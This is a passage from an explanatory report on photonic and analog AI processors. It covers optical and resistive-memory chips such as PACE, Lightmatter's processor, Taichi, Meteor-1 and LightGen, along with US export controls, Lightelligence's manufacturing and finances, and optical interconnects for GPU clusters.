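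The cache changes constantly, and resistive memory is slow to write and wears out. Suppose an array holds 4,096 tokens and the model processes 100 tokens per second, overwriting the oldest entries when the array is full. Each cell would then get a new value every 41 seconds and reach 150,000 writes, the number Wang and colleagues tested, after 71 days. A more practical design would keep the weights in analog memory and the cache in ordinary digital memory, but reading the cache would then be part of the digital work that limits the total gain.

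Phase-change materials could offer optical chips similar permanent storage. A pulse of heat switches them between a glassy and a crystalline state, which affect light differently, and the state remains when the power is off. Most programmable optical chips instead need constant heating to hold their settings. Zhou and Dong consider phase-change weights promising but say they still need faster writing, better endurance and more distinguishable levels. Tiny moving mirrors or waveguides last longer but need about 10 nanowatts each to hold their positions. For 8 billion weights, that would add up to 80 watts before any computing.

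### Multiplying two changing lists with light

In the attention step, a transformer compares tokens by multiplying the current token's list of numbers by the stored lists, called keys. None of these lists are fixed weights, so an etched plate cannot perform this step. *MDTransformer* (2026) describes an alternative from an earlier design, in which both inputs to the multiplication enter as light and the processor can change them at every step.

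Interference makes this possible. In the earlier example, waves with heights of 3 and 4 gave a brightness of 49 when in step and 1 when half a cycle apart. The difference is 48, or four times 3 × 4. In general, (*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)² = 4*ab*, so a chip can multiply any two numbers by subtracting one detector's reading from another's, without storing either number. Both numbers need converting, but a grid can reuse each converted signal by sending it to many detectors.

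These transformer designs are still mostly proposals. Zhu and colleagues remove half the weights of a mid-sized vision transformer, which lowers its accuracy by about one percentage point, and switch off the optical parts left idle. On their proposed processor, the product of energy and time is 2.5 times lower than on the best earlier optical design, which could mean, for example, that each falls by a factor of about 1.6. This comparison doesn't show an advantage over GPUs.

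### What more general optical processors have run

Sun and colleagues, who developed LightGen, use the term "speed-complexity trade-off" for the conflict between the speed of pure optics and the flexibility of electronics. They present LightGen as a sign that all-optical chips may become platforms for complex generative AI. The more general processors built so far have instead added electronics.

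PACE, from Lightelligence, is a hybrid of this kind. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having more than 16,000 optical components and a 64 × 64 matrix. It mainly solves optimization problems, such as dividing 64 people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite sides. The processor represents a division as 64 spots, each bright or dark. It multiplies them by the matrix of rivalries, compares each result with a threshold and sends the new pattern back through the optics. Noise helps because it can move the process out of a poor solution.

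*Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), an article by Lightelligence employees, reports that each PACE cycle takes 3 nanoseconds, that the results are accurate to 7.61 bits on average, and that PACE finds solutions about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs. Dumé gives a factor of 500 and a solution time of five nanoseconds. Five nanoseconds is less than two cycles, so that figure probably refers to a single step rather than a complete solution.

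This advantage comes from PACE's low latency. At its 1-gigahertz clock rate, its 64 × 64 matrix performs only about 8 trillion operations per second, a small fraction of a GPU's rating. PACE suits optimization loops because each step depends on the one before, so a GPU cannot speed them up by batching steps. Language models also produce tokens one after another, but each token takes billions of operations, so throughput and memory matter far more. Lightelligence's newer *PACE® 2* doubles the matrix width to 128, which by the formula above halves the number of conversions per operation.

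Lightmatter's processor, also described in a 2025 paper, is the closest to a general AI chip. It has run ResNet image-recognition networks, the 2018 language transformer BERT, and a program that learned to play Atari games. It has also classified film reviews and generated literary text. Programmers can use it through PyTorch and TensorFlow.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the optical processor reached 97.8% of the accuracy of a 32-bit digital computer without retraining the network. This ratio understates the increase in errors. If the digital version classified 95% of the images correctly, the optical version would classify 92.9% correctly, and the error rate would rise from 5% to 7.1%. Training the network for low precision can narrow the gap.

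Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second with 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or 0.82 TOPS/W. This is about the same as the A100's 16-bit rating and less than a fifth of the B200's 8-bit rating. LightGen's published efficiency is about 800 times that of Lightmatter's processor. Part of this gap comes from how the teams count operations, since Lightmatter counts those in programmable matrix multiplications and the LightGen team had to estimate how many its glass performs. The rest fits the trade-off that Sun and colleagues describe, because Lightmatter's processor uses much of its power to run converters and control circuits and to keep about a million optical components stable.

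Tsinghua's Taichi, from 2024, combines diffraction with programmable interference. Meng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale integrated photonic accelerators for ultralow-latency and universal AI computing*, cite the Taichi paper as *Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence*. Taichi's tasks were narrower than this title suggests. It sorted handwritten characters into 1,623 categories with about 92% accuracy and generated music and pictures in particular styles. At 160 TOPS/W, an operation uses 0.006 picojoules. With the converters assumed earlier, conversion alone would use all of that energy unless the matrix had at least 800 inputs and outputs.

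Meteor-1, from the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, increases speed by sending 100 wavelengths (colours) of light through the same optical circuit, each of which can carry a separate list of inputs (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Parallel optical computing capable of 100-wavelength multiplexing*). The team's figure of 2,560 TOPS is a theoretical peak for a clock rate of 50 gigahertz. That is 512 operations per wavelength in each clock cycle, the number needed to multiply one list of inputs by a 16 × 16 matrix.

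The extra wavelengths multiply the throughput but leave the conversion energy per operation unchanged, because every wavelength needs its own inputs and outputs. At full speed, a 16 × 16 matrix with 100 wavelengths would need 80 trillion input conversions per second and the same number of output conversions. At 10 picojoules per input-output pair, the converters would draw 800 watts.

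## Manufacturing, export controls and commercial use

Photonic and analog chips do their arithmetic without the tiny transistors of a modern GPU, so factories with older equipment can make them. This is the basis of the claim that they could ease China's shortage of advanced AI processors. *China's Xizhi Tech Pops in Hong Kong Trading Debut* (Yicai Global) reports that Lightelligence founder Yichen Shen believes restrictions on chip imports are helping China adopt optical technology far faster than other countries. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes light-based chips as a strategic way around the US controls.

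### What the controls restrict

Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the machines used to make them, to China. The main test is total processing performance, which is a chip's rated TOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The strictest rules start at a score of 4,800. The A100 GPU is just above that, at 624 × 8 = 4,992, and the B200 scores about 36,000. In December 2024, the United States extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to GPUs. In January 2026, it began reviewing licence applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, but kept its policy of refusing licences for stronger ones such as the B200.

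Lightelligence's PACE 2 optical processor is far below the threshold. It multiplies by a 128 × 128 matrix a billion times per second, or 33 TOPS, and with 8-bit outputs its score is about 260. It would take about 137 of these processors to match the rated arithmetic speed of one B200.

The export-control performance score means little for purely optical chips. If LightGen's published 35,700 TOPS counted as 8-bit operations, the chip would score eight times as high as the B200, even though it cannot run programs written for a GPU.

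### Why older factories are enough

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made ACCEL's circuit on a 180-nanometre process, which dates from the late 1990s. LightGen's layers are etched quartz, and the resistive memory in the factorization chip came from a university laboratory. None of the three chips required the most advanced chipmaking machines.

Digital chips improve as transistors shrink, because more of them fit on a chip and each uses less energy to switch. Optical parts gain much less from shrinking, because their size depends on the wavelength of the light. The squares on ACCEL's glass plates are 9,200 nanometres wide and LightGen's are 3,000, both many times wider than the smallest details of a 180-nanometre chip. The eight etching depths are also easy to produce, because three rounds of etching, 150, 300 and 600 nanometres deep, can be combined to give every depth from 0 to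 1,050 nanometres in steps of 150.

The electronics around the optics would still benefit from a newer process. In ACCEL, smaller switches and memory cells would leave more room for the photodiodes, which cover only 9% of the array. A general AI system also needs converters, control circuits and digital memory, all of which improve with newer processes.

### From one prototype to thousands

Alignment is the most obvious difficulty in manufacturing the two optical chips. Researchers can spend days adjusting one laboratory set-up, but a factory has to get the same result quickly and repeatedly. LightGen's pictures get visibly worse when a layer shifts by half a square, or 1.5 micrometres. An aluminium holder 10 millimetres long grows by more than 2 micrometres when it warms by 10 °C. A product would therefore need materials that expand less, or a design that tolerates the movement. Retraining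 ACCEL's circuit can correct for misalignment, but a factory would have to do this for every copy.

Slow fabrication can also be a bottleneck for photonic chips. *China team cuts 3D optical chip production time from hours to seconds* (Kong, 2026) describes a much faster way to make complex three-dimensional optical structures, published in July by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics and its partners. The method could help with stacked optics, though the light source and detectors would still need aligning.

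Silicon emits light very poorly, so lasers are usually made of other materials. Lightelligence keeps the lasers outside its PACE chips and brings in the light through a precisely positioned array of fibers. Thousands of microscopic solder bumps connect the optical chip to an electronic one, according to Lightelligence's draft prospectus (2026). Each of these connections adds cost and could be faulty.

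Yield, the share of finished chips that work, gets harder to maintain as the number of components grows. PACE 2's optical chip has more than 40,000 components on 600 square millimetres. If each component had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty and a single fault ruined the chip, fewer than 2% of chips would work. At 1 in 100,000, about two thirds would work. Designers can improve these odds by adding spare components or calibrating around faults.

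The next step for the Peking University factorizer would be to put the amplifiers on the same silicon as the memory cells, as Anatrix has done for the group's equation solver, and then to scale up towards the simulated design.

### The wafers that stayed in Hsinchu

Export controls have already affected Lightelligence's PACE 2, an optical chip that they do not ban. In June 2024, a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) in Hsinchu, Taiwan, finished making wafers for PACE 2 and returned the first of them. Others stayed at the foundry while it waited for instructions. In November 2024, the United States ordered some foundries to stop supplying certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. The prospectus does not name the foundry, but its description fits TSMC, the world's largest.

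Lightelligence negotiated for the remaining wafers throughout 2025. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, issued a classification for PACE 2 on 12 December, and the wafers arrived later that month. The company's lawyers advised that these dealings complied with US rules and that its current products and materials do not need US export licences. Lightelligence calls the overall effect on its business immaterial.

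Lightelligence has nevertheless moved later projects to foundries in mainland China. The move may require extra test runs, although the company reports that the new foundries have matched the old one's performance. Such a move is more practical for optical chips that do not depend on the smallest transistors than for a leading GPU.

Design software is harder to replace. Lightelligence's purchases from the United States rose from 26.3 million yuan in 2024 to 95.5 million in 2025, mainly because it bought more chip-design software and related services. Its software licences expire in late 2026 or early 2027. The company planned to renew them in mid-2026 and is looking for alternatives, but warns that a US ban could cut it off from updates and new licences. The export controls also cover the fast memory that processors for language models need.

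### What Lightelligence sells

Lightelligence (Xizhi in Chinese) listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 28 April 2026. Its shares rose about 380% that day, according to Stan. KrASIA's *Lightelligence debuts in Hong Kong as optoelectronic computing gains traction* reports that the company's market value at the close was above HK$80 billion (US$10.2 billion), more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. Kenny Ng, a strategist at Everbright Securities International, told China Daily (2026) that optical computing was still at an early commercial stage and that investors were betting on future earnings.

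Most of the company's revenue comes from optical interconnect, which moves data between electronic chips. The figures below, in millions of yuan, come from the prospectus and Shanghai Xizhi Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Period | Total revenue | Interconnect | Computing | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38.2 | 0 | 38.2 | 100% |
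| 2024 | 60.2 | 47.0 | 13.2 | 21.9% |
| 2025 | 106.4 | 84.3 | 22.1 | 20.8% |
| First half of 2026 | 79.8 | 60.7 | 19.1 | 23.9% |

In 2023, nearly 90% of Lightelligence's computing revenue came from development services rather than products. Product sales have since become the larger source, but the market is still tiny. The company counts 11.9 million yuan of its 2025 computing revenue as sales for commercial AI infrastructure, its first such sales. Its sales to one customer, an internet-technology research institute in Shanghai, came to the same amount, so the institute was probably the only buyer in that category.

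The company lost 1.34 billion yuan in 2025. About 843 million yuan of this was a non-cash loss from a change in the estimated value of investors' shares and similar instruments. The company spent 479 million yuan on research and development, 4.5 times its revenue.

Lightelligence's market share depends on how the market is defined. Caixin Global's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) puts it at 1.4% of the Chinese market for "scale-up" optical interconnect, which links GPUs closely enough to work like one large processor. KrASIA cites 88.3%, but only among independent suppliers. The 1.4% figure is more useful for judging the company's role in China's AI infrastructure.

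The company also says it was the first in the world to deploy "optoelectronic computing" on a large scale. It uses this term for both of its businesses, and the large deployments it lists are clusters of electronic GPUs connected by light.

### An optical processor at the office door

Lightelligence sells PACE 2 as a card that fits into a server alongside GPUs. The card performs matrix multiplications, while the GPUs or other electronic processors handle control, nonlinear functions and general computing. It can run the image-recognition model ResNet-50 and the language model Llama 2, but according to the company's prospectus, these cards are not meant to replace GPUs. Customers use the company's computing products mainly for research, technical trials and pilot projects.

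In July 2026, Lightelligence (Shanghai Xizhi Technology) launched LightCube, a compact, complete computer built around PACE 2, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The company first used it in the access-control system at its own offices, which serves hundreds of employees. It calls this the first stable, long-term use of optical computing in a busy real-world setting. The deployment is a useful reliability test, but ordinary low-cost chips already run access-control systems. The company plans to use LightCube next for AI models that assist its chip designers.

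Better energy efficiency would be a reason to buy photonic or analog chips even where GPUs are available. Lightelligence reports about 2.38 TOPS/W for the first PACE, including the external laser, which is roughly half the B200's rated 8-bit efficiency. The first PACE's main advantage is its short delay on certain optimization problems, which does little to relieve a shortage of processors for language models.

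Lightelligence is developing PACE 3 to enter that market. PACE 3 combines fast memory with a 256 × 256 optical matrix, which has four times as many entries as PACE 2's. At PACE 2's clock rate, the matrix would perform about 131 trillion operations per second, only 3% of the B200's rating. Lightelligence is aiming at the stage where language models generate text token by token, in which memory speed and delay often matter more than peak arithmetic speed. By August 2026, it had sent the designs of the optical and electronic chips for trial manufacture and had received the optical chip back. It plans to give customers engineering samples in the first half of 2027.

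Lightelligence lists immature software, yield, and customers' caution about new technology as obstacles for PACE 3. Developers need new compilers and training to use optical processors, whereas GPU users already have years of programs and tools. Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy whose forecasts the company cites, estimates that optical chips made up less than 0.5% of China's AI inference chips in 2025 and could reach 20% by 2040. Lightelligence expects optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale only after about 2035.

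### Why moving data comes first

Optical interconnects use light to carry digital data without changing it. In the simplest version, a bright pulse stands for 1 and a dim one for 0. If a bright pulse should arrive at 1.0 milliwatt but arrives at 0.9, the receiver still reads it as 1, and error-correcting codes can repair occasional mistakes. In an analog optical processor, the brightness represents the numerical result, so the same loss makes that result 10% too low.

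An interconnect also lets customers keep their existing GPUs and most of their software. It solves a problem they already have, which is that copper wires lose more of the signal as distances and data rates increase. Optical modules commonly plug into the edge of a server, which can leave more than a metre of copper between the module and the GPU. Newer designs put the optics about 10 centimetres from the GPU, or inside the same package, where the copper is only millimetres long. The shorter path saves power and carries more data.

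Lightelligence began with optical computing and developed interconnects using the chip-design skills it had gained. About 60% of its research staff were still working on computing at the end of 2025. The Chinese market for scale-up optical interconnect was worth an estimated 5.7 billion yuan that year, compared with 64 million yuan for optical computing products, according to the prospectus.

Lightmatter set the same priorities in April 2025, when it announced its optical processor. It presented the processor as a technology for the future and wrote that today "the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips". Its Passage interconnect is meant to solve that problem.

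Optical interconnects are a more believable way to ease China's GPU shortage than optical arithmetic. Lightelligence's LightSphere X system switches data between GPUs without converting the light to electricity. The company claims that this raises the share of the GPUs' rated speed that AI models use by more than 50%. If that share rose from 30% to 45%, 1,000 GPUs could do the work of 1,500. The claimed gain would vary with the model and the network that LightSphere X replaces. In July 2026, Lightelligence announced a cluster of several thousand GPUs using the system. Better interconnects cannot make up for missing GPUs indefinitely, since factories still have to produce the chips that do the computing.

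### A hundredfold gain on very small images

Peking University's optical interconnect of July 2026 used light to carry data, but five programmable electronic chips (FPGAs) did all the arithmetic. Zhang (2026) reports in *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* that the system made AI inference more than 100 times faster with a ninth of the computing resources.

A silicon photonic transceiver at each FPGA turns electrical signals into light and back at 400 gigabits per second, using four wavelengths that carry 100 gigabits each. An optical switch with 16 inputs and 16 outputs directs the light to another FPGA. Because all four wavelengths share one port, the switch could serve 16 processors instead of four, with a total capacity of 6.4 terabits per second. It loses less than 5 decibels, so at least 32% of the light gets through, and Ashok reports in *All-Optical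 Supernode Boosts AI Chip Communication* that the system needs no optical amplifier. The team tested 20 routes, and all were error-free after digital correction.

For the speed test, the researchers divided a five-layer neural network among the five FPGAs, one layer each. The network removed noise from 32 × 32 pixel pictures of clothing. As soon as the first FPGA finished its layer, it sent the result to the second and started on the next picture, so all five could work at once. *Przyspieszyli kluczową technologie ponad sto razy. Chiny połączyły chipy światłem* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that the FPGAs processed 1,000 pictures in 105 microseconds, while a GPU took 15.6 milliseconds, about 149 times as long. The FPGAs' rated speed was about 2 trillion operations per second, roughly a ninth of the GPU's 17 trillion.

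The published figures imply that each picture took about 200,000 operations, roughly a hundredth as many as the network used to compare ACCEL with the A100. At its full rated speed, the GPU would have needed about 12 microseconds for all 1,000 pictures. It took more than 1,000 times that long because it was almost idle, like the A100 in the ACCEL comparison. The FPGAs were busy almost all the time because their circuits were made for this one network.

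The fast optical links contributed to the speed. If each FPGA passed on one 32 × 32 image of 32-bit numbers every 0.105 microseconds, it sent about 310 gigabits per second, most of the link's capacity. However, short copper cables can also carry 400 gigabits per second, so the same five FPGAs might have been nearly as fast without optical links, which become more valuable over longer distances and with many more chips. The ratio of 149 mainly measures the advantage of a dedicated pipeline over a GPU on a tiny task, and large language models would use a GPU much more fully.

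### A new laboratory in Shanghai and a German rival

Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where LightGen's lead researcher works, and Lightelligence opened a photonic computing laboratory on 10 June 2026. The Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems will work on chip designs, optical components, algorithms and commercial applications. Its director, Zou Weiwen, called photonic computing an important way to increase computing power, with advantages in bandwidth, delay and energy efficiency (Jiang, 2026, *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*). But Zou cautioned that researchers must solve fundamental scientific problems before the chips can reach their theoretical performance.

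The German company Q.ANT is also developing optical processors to work beside GPUs. On 17 November 2026, it presented the NPU Gen 2+, which uses light to calculate discrete Fourier transforms. These transforms describe a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The transform of two numbers is their sum and difference, so 3 and 4 become 7 and −1. The weights in these sums never change, so they can be built into the optics instead of being loaded from memory.

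Q.ANT demonstrated a language model on its processor and an AMD GPU, with optical Fourier transforms in place of an attention layer, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*. Both methods combine information from many tokens, but attention calculates its weights from the text, while a Fourier transform's weights are fixed. Google researchers tried this replacement on digital hardware in 2021, and their models kept 92% to 97% of the language model BERT's accuracy on a standard set of tests. Q.ANT's announcement gives no accuracy, speed or energy figures for the demonstration. The company plans to sell systems with the new processor in the second half of 2027, about when Lightelligence's customers should be testing PACE 3.

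### Where the three chips stand

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed ACCEL, LightGen or Peking University's factorization chip outside the laboratory, or that an independent group has tested any of them. ACCEL has been public for more than three years. Its successor, LightGen, does a different job and is also still a prototype. Anatrix's AX100 is a separate commercial chip related to the factorization chip. Lightelligence's PACE processors use programmable optical circuits instead of LightGen's etched glass, so their sales don't show demand for LightGen.
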